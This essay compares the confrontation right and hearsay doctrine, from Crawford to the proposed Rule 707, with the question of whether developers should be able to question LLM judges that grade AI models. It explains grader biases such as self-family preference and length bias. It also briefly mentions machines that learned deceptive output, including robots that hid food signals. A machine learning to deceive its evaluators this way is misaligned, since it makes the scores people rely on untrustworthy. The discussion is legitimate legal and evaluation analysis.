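# Confrontation rights and LLM judges: whether questioning an automated grader can do the work of cross-examination

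## What the right of confrontation demands and what an LLM judge does

The right of confrontation lets a person on trial for a crime face and question the people whose statements the prosecution uses as evidence. In the United States it comes from the Sixth Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1791. Defence lawyers exercise it mainly through cross-examination, the questioning of a witness called by the other side. An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text) that grades or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Evaluators, meaning the companies, institutes and auditors that test AI models, now give these judges work that people used to do. They report the scores, usually without anyone having questioned the judge.

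A developer whose model gets a bad score from an LLM judge is in a position like that of a criminal defendant facing a damaging statement from a witness who is not in court to answer for it. How much this resemblance matters depends on what the right of confrontation demands and why.

### The Confrontation Clause and the hearsay rule

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives the accused in all criminal prosecutions the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Justia's *Confrontation*, an annotated guide to the case law, traces the standard account of the Clause's purpose to an 1895 decision. In that account, the Clause was meant to stop prosecutors from reading out sworn statements that officials had taken in private instead of producing a witness whom the accused could examine. Live questioning let the accused test the witness's recollection and conscience and let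 the jury watch the witness's manner. Until 1965 the Clause bound only the federal courts, but it now also binds the states, where most American prosecutions take place.

The hearsay rule is separate from the right of confrontation, although they overlap. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Suppose a shopkeeper testifies that a neighbour told her the van was red. This is hearsay if a party uses it to prove the van's colour, but not if the party only wants to show that the neighbour was awake and talking. The neighbour, who made the out-of-court statement, is called the declarant. The rule excludes hearsay from both civil and criminal trials, with many exceptions, including dying declarations, business records, remarks between conspirators and what patients tell a doctor. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth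 describes the exceptions as largely a matter of tradition, without empirical support. Justia defines hearsay as a person's earlier statements, and evidence law requires a declarant who intends to assert something, which has allowed courts to hold that a machine's printout is not hearsay.

In 1970 the Supreme Court refused to treat the Confrontation Clause as a restatement of the hearsay rule. It had more than once found a violation of confrontation rights where a recognised hearsay exception applied, and it added that a breach of the hearsay rule does not automatically breach the Clause. The distinction is useful for automated grading because an LLM judge's output is by definition not hearsay, which leaves open whether anyone should rely on an accusation that the accused had no chance to test.

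### *Crawford v. Washington*

Courts used to apply the Confrontation Clause as a test of reliability. Under *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), a prosecutor could use an unavailable witness's statement if it bore adequate "indicia of reliability", which meant that it fell within a "firmly rooted" hearsay exception or that a court found particular reasons to trust it. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004).

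Michael Crawford stabbed Kenneth Lee, who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. Crawford claimed self-defence, so it mattered a good deal whether Lee had reached for a weapon first. Sylvia had given the police a recorded account that arguably fitted self-defence less well than her husband's. She did not testify, because the state's marital privilege generally kept one spouse from testifying without the other's consent, so the prosecution played the recording instead. Three courts assessed whether her account was reliable. The trial court found that it was, partly because Sylvia was an eyewitness and had been answering questions from a "neutral" police officer. The court of appeals weighed nine factors and found it unreliable, noting among other things that she had admitted shutting her eyes during the stabbing. The Washington Supreme Court found it reliable because both spouses'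 accounts were vague on the same point.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a court's finding of reliability could not take the place of cross-examination. He accepted that the Confrontation Clause ultimately aims at reliable evidence, but he read it as guaranteeing a particular procedure for establishing reliability, "testing in the crucible of cross-examination". He compared doing without confrontation because testimony is obviously reliable to doing without a jury because the defendant is obviously guilty.

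Scalia's leading historical example was the treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh in 1603. The prosecution read the jury an accusation that Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged accomplice, had made when the Privy Council examined him. Raleigh demanded that Cobham come and say it in front of him. The judges refused, and the jury convicted. The prosecution had good arguments for believing Cobham: he had incriminated himself too, he had not spoken in the heat of passion, and nobody had promised him a pardon. A court applying *Roberts* might have accepted all of them. Raleigh was free to confront the men who read the accusation aloud, but that was of no use to him. Scalia took this as the reason the Clause must cover statements made outside the courtroom.

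The rule in *Crawford* covers only testimonial statements, roughly those made to serve as evidence for a prosecution. Scalia started from an old dictionary definition of testimony as a solemn declaration made to establish some fact, and he contrasted a formal statement to government officers with a casual remark to an acquaintance. He then quoted several definitions of "testimonial" without choosing among them. One covers only formalised material such as affidavits, depositions and confessions. Another covers statements the declarant would reasonably expect prosecutors to use, and another covers statements an objective witness would expect to be available at a later trial. Police interrogations and earlier testimony qualify under any of these definitions. If the declarant does not appear at trial, the prosecution may use a testimonial statement only if the declarant is unavailable and the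 defendant had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine.

The Clause requires only an opportunity for cross-examination, since a defendant may waive the right. According to a footnote in the opinion, the Clause does not limit the use of a declarant's earlier statements if the declarant appears and answers questions. It also does not bar a statement that the prosecution offers for a purpose other than proving its truth.

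Scalia's practical case against *Roberts* is more relevant to automated grading than his historical argument is. He showed that courts had cited opposite facts as evidence that a statement was reliable. One court trusted a statement because it was detailed, another because the damaging part was "fleeting". One relied on the speaker being in custody, another on the speaker being free. Colorado's highest court trusted one statement because it came immediately after the events and another because two years had gone by. A plurality of the Supreme Court had thought it "highly unlikely" that accomplices' confessions could pass the test, yet in a study that Scalia cited, appellate courts had admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases. A list of reliability factors with no fixed weights will support almost any conclusion. Some relevant facts are also missing from the record.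 The trial court had called the police officer neutral, but the police had told Sylvia that her release depended on how the investigation went, and only questioning could have brought out how she saw her own position.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed that the conviction could not stand but saw no need to overrule *Roberts*. He saw cross-examination as a way to get at the truth, unnecessary when a statement is already trustworthy enough. He added that questioning cannot always reproduce the evidence it is meant to test. For example, what conspirators say to each other during the plot may be better evidence than what one of them later says in court. People who think a well-tested automated grader needs no questioning are in effect taking Rehnquist's side.

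### Laboratory reports and surrogate witnesses

The confrontation cases closest to an LLM judge are those about laboratory tests, because they also involve a technical procedure that returns a result about a sample. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used three certificates from a state laboratory to show that seized bags contained cocaine. The analysts had sworn to the certificates before a notary but did not testify. The U.S. Supreme Court majority treated the certificates as affidavits and held that the defendant was entitled to question the analysts.

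Massachusetts had argued that the results of "neutral, scientific testing" are not open to distortion as an account of past events is. The 5–4 majority replied that this argument was a return to *Roberts*, and doubted that forensic testing was as neutral or as reliable as the state claimed. In the majority's view, confrontation exposes incompetent analysts as well as dishonest ones. Scalia wrote that questioning an analyst would test honesty, proficiency and methodology, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog's *Law need not bow to chemistry*.

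Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) considered a surrogate witness, someone who testifies in place of the person who did the work. Caylor, the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol, was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial. The state sent a colleague, Razatos, who knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had taken no part in the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted his testimony, reasoning that the "true accuser" was the gas chromatograph and that Caylor had merely copied out its number, according to the extract published by Indiana Courts (2011). The Supreme Court reversed, again by 5–4 according to SCOTUSblog's *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*. Caylor had certified more than a number, including that the blood sample reached him with its seal unbroken. Razatos could not convey what Caylor had known or observed, or expose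 any lapse or lie on Caylor's part. Because the certificate went beyond the machine's reading, the majority did not have to address a document that contained only a reading.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a subtler substitution in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). An analyst named Elizabeth Rast had tested eight items from a shed where police found Jason Smith, but she left the laboratory before the trial. The state instead called Greggory Longoni, who had no connection with the case. He read Rast's records, told the jury which tests she had run and that she had followed the laboratory's practices, and then gave an "independent opinion" on four of the items, reaching the same conclusions she had. Arizona's courts allowed this, holding that Rast's notes were admitted only to show the basis of Longoni's opinion, not to prove that their contents were true. The Supreme Court had split over the same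 reasoning in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012) without producing a majority opinion, and lower courts had disagreed about it since.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court rejected it. If Rast had made up what she recorded in her notes, Kagan reasoned, Longoni's opinion "would have counted for nothing". The Arizona court had also said that Smith could have called Rast himself. Kagan, citing *Melendez-Diaz*, answered that the prosecution must produce its own witnesses. Under her opinion, a substitute expert may still describe how the laboratory normally works, explain forensic techniques in general terms, or say what would follow if some fact were true, provided that the prosecution proves that fact separately. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed only with the result. Alito thought the ruling would push experts back to the clumsy hypothetical questions that the rules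 of evidence had abandoned half a century earlier.

The justices sent the case back to Arizona's courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. Since 2006 the Court has mostly answered such questions by looking at a statement's primary purpose. An emergency call describing an attack, for example, is not testimonial because the caller is seeking help. Kagan suggested that laboratory records might also fall outside the Clause if the analyst kept them mainly for accreditation, internal quality control or as reminders. She noted that books, journals and scientific studies generally raise no serious difficulty because their authors do not prepare them as evidence.

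This body of law may not last in its present form. On 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Cid Franklin, whom a New York jury had convicted with the help of a report that a bail agency's employee wrote after interviewing him. The employee never testified. New York's highest court had allowed the report because its purpose was administrative. Justice Alito (2025), in *Franklin v. New York*, called for the Court to reconsider *Crawford*, citing newer historical research that questions its account of the common law and two decades of inconsistent results. In a separate statement, Justice Neil Gorsuch criticized the primary-purpose test, which he thought the Court had arrived at by accident. He suggested asking instead whether the government is using a statement at trial in place of live testimony. That would probably widen the right, whereas Alito left open the possibility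 of an entirely different rule. Gorsuch's question is easier to apply to grading, because an evaluator may build one grader for research, product testing and audits all at once, and a developer has reason to care about how someone then uses the score.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says automated graders are attractive because human grading is expensive and slow, and the number of evaluations has grown. Its *LLM judges on trial* uses "autograder" and "LLM-as-judge" interchangeably.

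An LLM judge grades an item, which consists of a task, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer given by the model under test. Some items also include a reference answer for comparison. The evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria that might require an answer to name the interaction and tell the user to speak to a pharmacist. The evaluator then combines the rubric and the item with instructions and a required reply format to form the prompt, the complete text given to the judge.

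The model generates a reply from this prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The reply typically contains a rationale (the written reasons) and a verdict (the score, label or preference for that item). If the prompt asks for reasons first, the model computes the verdict from input that includes those reasons. If the verdict comes first, the written reasons cannot have influenced it. Many recent models also generate working before the reply, which the evaluator may not have access to.

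A short program then extracts the verdict and stores or discards the rest. UK AISI lists the usual scales: pass or fail, a grade such as coherence from 1 to 10, or a count of mistakes. For *n* items with verdicts *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the simplest aggregate score is the average, (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)/*n*. If 410 of 500 answers pass, the model scores 82%. Someone who reads only the published result may see that score without seeing any of the individual verdicts.

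An LLM judge can also make pairwise comparisons instead of scoring single answers. The prompt then contains two answers to the same task, usually from different models, and the verdict is a preference for one of them or a tie. Evaluators combine these verdicts into a win rate. When many models are compared, they often convert the wins into ratings, using a formula in which model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). Here *a* and *b* are the models' ratings, so two models with equal ratings each have an even chance.

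What a developer could contest would depend on whether the judge grades single answers or compares pairs. With single answers, the developer could contest whether an answer met the rubric and whether the pass mark was in the right place. A pairwise verdict has no fixed standard, so a good answer can still lose to a stronger one. The developer could also contest the order in which the prompt presented the two answers.

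UK AISI also reports that some studies have found systematic biases in these graders. They tend to give higher marks to outputs from models of their own family, and they can favour longer answers, a particular style or certain keywords. The institute distinguishes these biases from random noise. Averaging over more items reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. If a grader adds half a point to every long answer, and one model always writes long answers, that model's average stays half a point too high however many items the evaluator runs.

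### The four things that cross-examination looks for

Writers on evidence usually give four reasons why a sincere-sounding statement may mislead. The witness may have perceived the event wrongly, may remember it wrongly, may be lying, or may have used words that the listener misunderstands. In the cases above, Sylvia Crawford had shut her eyes, her husband told the police that he sometimes remembers things wrong, and Cobham, according to Raleigh, was hoping for the King's favour. For the fourth reason, Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" of an identification. The witness means about eighty per cent sure and the jury hears ninety-nine, but one question in court would clear up the misunderstanding.

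Roth argues that machines have comparable failings, which she calls black box dangers, and sorts them into falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. She wrote in 2017 about breath-alcohol meters and DNA software, but most of her scheme fits an LLM judge.

Perception has the clearest counterpart. Roth prefers the term "analytical error", which includes coding mistakes, programmers' bad assumptions, and patterns a system learned from training data that do not hold in the world. A grader makes this kind of error when it misses a correct step in a long proof, or when it marks by length though the rubric asks for accuracy.

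The problem of ambiguity in human testimony applies almost unchanged to an LLM judge's scores. A 7 out of 10 for coherence has no agreed meaning, and a reader may take it for a stronger or weaker judgement than the grader's other marks would support. A human witness can clarify what she meant, but when an LLM judge is asked to explain its score, separate evidence is needed to tell whether the explanation has anything to do with how it produced the score.

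Sincerity is harder to apply to a model, which takes no oath and cannot bargain for a shorter prison sentence. For machines, Roth instead considers output that is false by design, such as the misleading emissions reports that covert software produced in Volkswagen diesel cars during pollution tests. She allows that a machine may also learn to produce such output without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots competing for food came to suppress the signals that revealed its location to others. With an LLM judge, the concern about design is about the evaluator, who chose the model, wrote the rubric and might have a stake in the result. The judge's tendency to favour models of its own family looks like partiality, though nobody need have planned it.

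Memory is the exception. Roth accepts that machines do not suffer memory loss, and an LLM judge has the whole item in its prompt when it produces a verdict, so no recollection has time to fade. The difficulty comes later, if somebody wants to ask about the verdict. The model ordinarily retains nothing from the run, so the evaluator has to feed the stored prompt and reply back into it. If the evaluator stored only the verdict, or the provider has since withdrawn that version of the model, the developer is questioning a substitute that has at best read the file, much as Longoni had.

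### Which of the Clause's reasons could apply

The Confrontation Clause gives a developer no right to question an LLM judge, because it applies only to criminal prosecutions. A developer who disputes a benchmark score or an audit finding faces no criminal charge, and the Clause would not apply in civil court either. Any case for questioning the grader has to rest on the reasons behind the right, some of which apply better than others to an LLM judge.

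*Crawford* rests on distrust of officials who declare a statement reliable by picking from a list of favourable factors. Of the reasons for confrontation, this one depends least on what kind of thing the grader is. It applies, if anything, more strongly to an evaluator than to a trial judge, because the same organisation chooses the grader, writes its instructions, reports its output and vouches for it. The rule that the side relying on a statement must produce its source also makes sense here, at least as a duty to keep and hand over the prompts, replies and exact model version, which the developer usually cannot obtain any other way. An opportunity to test the evidence need not mean a hearing on every item. A developer with 90 failed answers out of 500 might contest a dozen.

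The surrogate cases also apply fairly directly. An engineer who explains how the evaluator's grading set-up normally works is doing what the U.S. Supreme Court said Longoni could properly do. If she also reads out the stored rationale for one failed answer and adds that, in her independent opinion, the fail was right, her opinion depends on that rationale, as Longoni's depended on Rast's notes. She can avoid this by grading the answer herself from scratch, because the full text that the LLM judge graded is still available. Longoni could not redo Rast's analysis from the records alone.

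Other parts of the confrontation tradition barely apply to an LLM judge. A jury watches a witness's manner and expects that lying to someone's face is difficult, but a model's output has no equivalent. The comparison with a witness is also open to dispute, since a grader that applies a rubric to an answer arguably does the work of a court. The central claim of the tradition is that questioning people brings out errors that a paper record hides. This may or may not be true of a language model, because its answers under questioning come from the same process that produced the verdict.

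One further difference favours Rehnquist. An evaluator can test an LLM judge on many items for which human experts have already settled the right answer, and count how often it is correct. A court could not have run a comparable test on Sylvia Crawford, because it could not have shown her the stabbing repeatedly and counted how often she described it correctly.

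## The view that a tested method needs no questioning

Rehnquist's position is most persuasive when the evidence comes from a machine. Cross-examination tests a witness's memory, honesty and choice of words, and a program that processes every sample in the same way gives it little to test. The likely faults are in the method, so they recur across samples. Anyone can find and count them by running the method on enough samples with known answers. Questioning the technician who started the run may not reveal them, because the technician may not know about them. On this view, a court should decide whether to accept a machine's output based on how the method has performed in tests.

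The view can justify excluding evidence as well as admitting it. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney apply it to generative AI in an article excerpted in the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. They accept that no expert can explain exactly how a generative model arrived at a particular output, but argue that independent testing could justify admitting the output anyway if it showed that the model was accurate and gave consistent results for the same input. They borrow a comparison from the AI scholars Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether a person would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no such explanation. Feigenson and Carney had found no tests of generative models that would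 satisfy a federal court. They concluded that a model's output should probably be excluded without credible test data, however well somebody can explain it.

### Why courts do not treat machine output as a statement

American courts have reached a similar position, mainly through how they define a statement. Most apply to the Confrontation Clause the same reasoning that keeps machine output outside the hearsay rule, which is that only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court considered laboratory readouts showing alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The laboratory's director testified, but the technicians who had run the samples did not. The majority held that the readouts came from the machines and were not statements by the technicians. Because the machines were not witnesses either, the Clause did not apply. The U.S. Supreme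 Court has not settled whether the Clause covers a machine's reading alone, since the certificate in *Bullcoming* contained more than that.

A 2015 case about Google Earth shows that courts expect the scrutiny to come from authentication rules instead. The defendant, charged with re-entering the United States illegally, said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a satellite image with a digital tack at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The appeals court held that a tack the program placed automatically was not hearsay, although one placed and labelled by hand would have been. Someone who doubted the program could still object that the prosecution had not authenticated its output. The prosecution would then have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy", the court said in a passage quoted by *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal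 Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition.

The core of the doctrine is sensible, because requiring the cross-examination of a chromatograph would exclude its results. Courts also make an exception when a machine only stores or passes on what a person said, as with an email, and treat the person as the declarant.

However, the check that courts rely on in place of cross-examination is weak. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate an item by describing the process behind it and showing that this process "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the item authentic, a lower standard than the one for expert testimony. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only nineteen federal opinions that discussed the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering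 the evidence had relied on the provision in only two of them. The count leaves out rulings without a written opinion, so parties may rely on the provision more often than the count suggests. One of the nineteen cases involved AI, which someone had allegedly used to decrypt and organise a set of messages. The court declined to give blanket admission to the resulting spreadsheets because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their reliability.

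### *People v. Wakefield*

John Wakefield's lawyers made the best-known attempt to have a court treat software as a witness. Wakefield stood trial in Schenectady, New York, in 2015 for a murder and robbery committed five years earlier. The evidence included DNA that several people had left on the same items. The prosecution had it analysed with TrueAllele, a program created by Mark Perlin and owned by him and his company, Cybergenetics.

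A laboratory instrument displays a DNA sample as a series of peaks, whose heights reflect how much of each genetic variant is present. When several people's DNA is mixed, their peaks overlap. Analysts traditionally set a minimum height and ignored anything below it as possible noise. TrueAllele takes what specialists call a continuous approach, which uses the heights themselves. It tries a very large number of combinations of genetic profiles and mixing proportions, and gives more weight to those that would better explain the observed peaks. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

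LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) / P(peaks | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means that the observed peaks are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. It is not the odds that the suspect contributed, which also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence alone put the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA result would raise them to 100 to 1.

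New York courts admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, which they decide at a *Frye* hearing. Before that hearing, Wakefield's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, arguing that the program's report was testimonial and that Wakefield could not confront his accusers without the code. The code ran to about 170,000 lines, and Perlin had taken the software through 25 versions, according to Quimbee's *People v. Wakefield*, a study guide to the case. The trial court refused the request, finding that the code was not a witness and that the defence could cross-examine Perlin at trial, according to New York Law Journal's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022).

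The defence tried again on 10 March 2015, during the trial. This time it argued that the code was "the declarant", which would make the program a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront. The Schenectady County District Attorney (2015) called the argument completely novel. Michael Coccoma, the trial judge, noted in his *Decision and Order* (2015) that he had already ruled on access to the code in February, but he considered the new motion on its merits and again refused.

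The motion was novel, but the worry behind it was reasonable. Perlin could tell the jury what he had designed the program to do, but the likelihood ratios depended on what it actually did, and his answers could not reveal a coding mistake he had never noticed. People who hold the reliability view would reply that tests on known mixtures run the code itself, whatever its author believes about it, and that a mistake serious enough to matter should show up in the results.

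At the *Frye* hearing, the court heard that journals had published evaluations of TrueAllele, that the federal government and several states used it, and that courts in three other states had admitted its results. It found the program generally accepted. The jury convicted Wakefield of first-degree murder and first-degree robbery, and he received a life sentence. An intermediate appeals court upheld the conviction in 2019. It considered the report testimonial but regarded Perlin, not his code, as the declarant. It allowed that an AI system might be one in some future case.

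New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, affirmed on 26 April 2022. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote in *People v Wakefield* that the trial court had not abused its discretion in accepting the continuous approach. New York Appellate Digest (2022) summarises the ruling as holding that the defence had no right to the source code for either the *Frye* hearing or confrontation. Three members of the court, in a concurrence, suggested a compromise for later cases, in which a court could issue a protective order that let the defence examine the code while safeguarding the owner's commercial interests. In an earlier California case, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency*, an appeals court relied on trade secrecy to overturn an order to disclose the code of the same software, TrueAllele, to Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a 1977 murder.

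*Wakefield* supports the reliability view less fully than its outcome suggests. The same court had been stricter two years earlier in *People v. Williams*, which concerned a different DNA program. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) explains that a slim majority in *Williams* reasoned that the trial court should not have admitted the program's output without a full hearing on its general acceptance. The *Wakefield* courts also never had to decide whether reliability was enough by itself, because Perlin testified.

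DiFiore also wrote the opinion in *People v. John* (2016), in which the Court of Appeals refused to let a surrogate witness testify in place of the analysts who had produced DNA profiles. Her reason, quoted by Courthouse News, was that those analysts had carried out an "independent and qualitative analysis" of the data. Together, the two cases suggest that the right to question someone applies when a person has made a judgement about the particular sample. When an LLM judge grades an answer, usually nobody at the evaluator makes any judgement about that answer, so the verdict looks more like TrueAllele's output. But the evaluator has no real counterpart to Perlin, who wrote the program. The engineer who writes a rubric and a prompt usually had no part in building the model that applies them, and even the model's builders did not write its decision rules line by line.

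### Standardised processes and human judgement

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn provide the theory behind the reliability view in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They argue that evidence law still centres on witnesses. Trials in 1719 relied on eyewitnesses and confessions, but much modern proof comes from standardised processes such as forensic analysis, chemical testing and machine record-keeping. The oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination were designed for people and do little to test a process. Cheng and Nunn think the Supreme Court decided *Melendez-Diaz* wrongly, because a drug certificate reports the result of a routine procedure and the chemist will not remember the sample anyway.

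They do not want courts to take processes on trust, so they propose enhanced discovery, which would give the other side much fuller access to information about the process before trial. They also want more black-box testing, in which testers feed a system inputs with known answers and count its errors without looking inside it. Someone facing an LLM judge's score would gain more from these measures than from an hour questioning the evaluator's engineer.

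In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), Andrea Roth agrees with Cheng and Nunn that cross-examination is a poor test of a process, but she disputes their division of evidence into the work of persons and the work of processes. They treat a hair analyst's report as entirely witness-based and the DNA profile in *Williams v. Illinois* as entirely process-based. Roth points out that the hair analyst relies on training, office protocols and other people's studies, and that the DNA laboratory relied on people to decide which peaks to treat as noise and when to depart from the standard rules. The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* also combined a machine's result with a chemist's sworn assurance that somebody had calibrated and cleaned it.

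For the same reason, Roth thinks Cheng and Nunn should have gone further. When an eyewitness has picked a defendant out of a set of photographs, the defendant would learn more from a recording of the procedure and an expert on misidentification than from cross-examining a sincere witness. Roth would drop the labels and ask, for each kind of evidence, what information a jury needs to judge its worth. If cross-examining a chemist would achieve little, a court could require the laboratory to keep and hand over its maintenance and contamination logs.

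Roth also points out that black-box tests can show how often DNA software wrongly includes someone who did not contribute to a sample. They cannot easily show whether a reported likelihood ratio of 10 trillion is ten times too high, because nobody has a correct ratio to compare it with. Some LLM judges present the same difficulty. An evaluator can check pass-or-fail verdicts on arithmetic against the right answers, but no independent fact makes an essay's coherence a 7 rather than a 6.

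Her account fits automated grading better than Cheng and Nunn's. The model applies a rubric in a standardised way, but people chose the model, worded the criteria and set the pass mark. They may also have decided which strange-looking verdicts to discard. A test of the whole arrangement covers those choices only if the evaluator kept them fixed between the test and the disputed run.

### Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

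Federal courts already apply a version of the reliability view to expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Trial judges enforce these requirements under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which lists testing and error rates among the factors to consider.

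Two rulings described in the Advisory Committee's papers show how this works when an expert relies on software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two tools to value patents. He could not explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had given all its input factors equal weight without connecting them to a patent's value. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court rejected calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The expert could not remember what he had typed into it, and when the court tried Copilot, the same prompt produced a different figure each time. An evaluator may make similar mistakes in grading, by weighting the parts of a rubric arbitrarily or failing to keep the prompt.

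Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not cover an AI system's output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such output. The draft published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Under the draft, a court could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

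Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, supports the rule because leaving out an expert should not make AI evidence easier to admit. He argues that if an expert who relies on AI must show that it is reliable, a party who uses the AI's output without an expert should have to show the same. Some critics consider the *Daubert* standards too flexible to regulate AI. Capra replies that these critics underestimate courts that are already applying the standards to it, and cites *Jackson* and *Weber*.

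The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. A New York City Bar Association committee found it unclear how the draft applied to computers and software, which can produce both simple records and inferences. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" would cover evidence from devices ranging from household appliances to mobile phones, most of which courts already accept without difficulty.

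In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal. As *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* sets it out, the new text applies only to "a product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers at trial without an expert. Its main provisions are:

- The party offering the evidence must establish the four conditions taken from Rule 702.
- That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". A court may accept other proof of reliability only in "exceptional circumstances".
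- The other side must receive reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not cover facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

An LLM judge's verdict would fall within that definition. The requirement for an expert is the most important change, because even a party with excellent validation data would normally have to produce someone who could explain the system and be questioned by the other side.

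The committee decided to seek experts' views at its autumn meeting and then publish the rule again for comment, rather than advance the new text. The rule therefore cannot take effect before December 2029, and it may never take effect. By early November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* had reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

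Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different way to close the gap. He notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit. This would reverse the doctrine that only people make statements. It would also make a good test record no longer the only consideration, because hearsay law excludes a statement unless there is a reason to admit it.

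### An LLM judge in a copyright case

A federal court in California is considering whether an expert may rely on an LLM judge. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). One of the authors' experts used an LLM judge in testing and concluded that an AI model had memorised the authors' works and styles.

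The companies want the court to exclude this expert. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports their argument that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" what it produces does not make someone an expert. Mealey's *Expert's LLM-As-Judge Methodology Easily Surpasses Admissibility Bar* (2026) reports the authors' response that their witness is an expert in how language models are trained and used, that the bar for admission is low, and that relying on an LLM for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion.

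The companies' complaint resembles the one about Longoni in *Smith v. Arizona*, that a witness is presenting someone else's conclusion as his own. In a civil case, though, they have to raise it under Rule 702, as a question about method. An opinion that a model has memorised a passage should be fairly easy to test, because anyone can compare the model's output with the book and so find out how often the LLM judge recognises copied text. An opinion that a model has absorbed an author's style is harder to test, because readers can reasonably disagree about whether two passages share a style.

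Charles Breyer, the trial judge, was due on 30 October 2026 to hear the dispute and both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. The court has moved the hearing to 18 December and will hold it only by video. The case timeline on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World showed no ruling as of 4 December.

### Reliability in place of procedure

The main objection to the reliability view is that the Supreme Court rejected it in *Crawford*, which held that a court's finding of reliability cannot replace confrontation. This objection has legal force only in criminal trials. Civil courts routinely admit expert evidence on a finding of reliability, sometimes leniently. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a ruling on Sawyer, an expert whose report contained AI-generated citation errors. The court declined to exclude his opinions because they otherwise rested on a reliable scientific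 method, and left his failure to check the sources to be addressed at trial.

The Sawyer ruling also shows that civil courts do not treat a finding of reliability as a substitute for questioning. The finding allows the expert to testify, and the other side can then question him. The companies in *Mosaic* would have the same opportunity if Breyer admitted the authors' expert and the case went to trial. A developer who reads an LLM judge's score in a published audit has no hearing on its reliability and no witness to question.

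Outside the courts, the nearest legal guide is the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds government bodies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must let welfare recipients confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses before cutting off their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability payments without a prior hearing, partly because those decisions usually depended on standard medical reports rather than anyone's credibility. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of error and how far an extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. By that test, the case for questioning an LLM judge depends heavily on whether questioning would reduce its errors. Due process doesn't bind private evaluators, but they could reasonably borrow the test.

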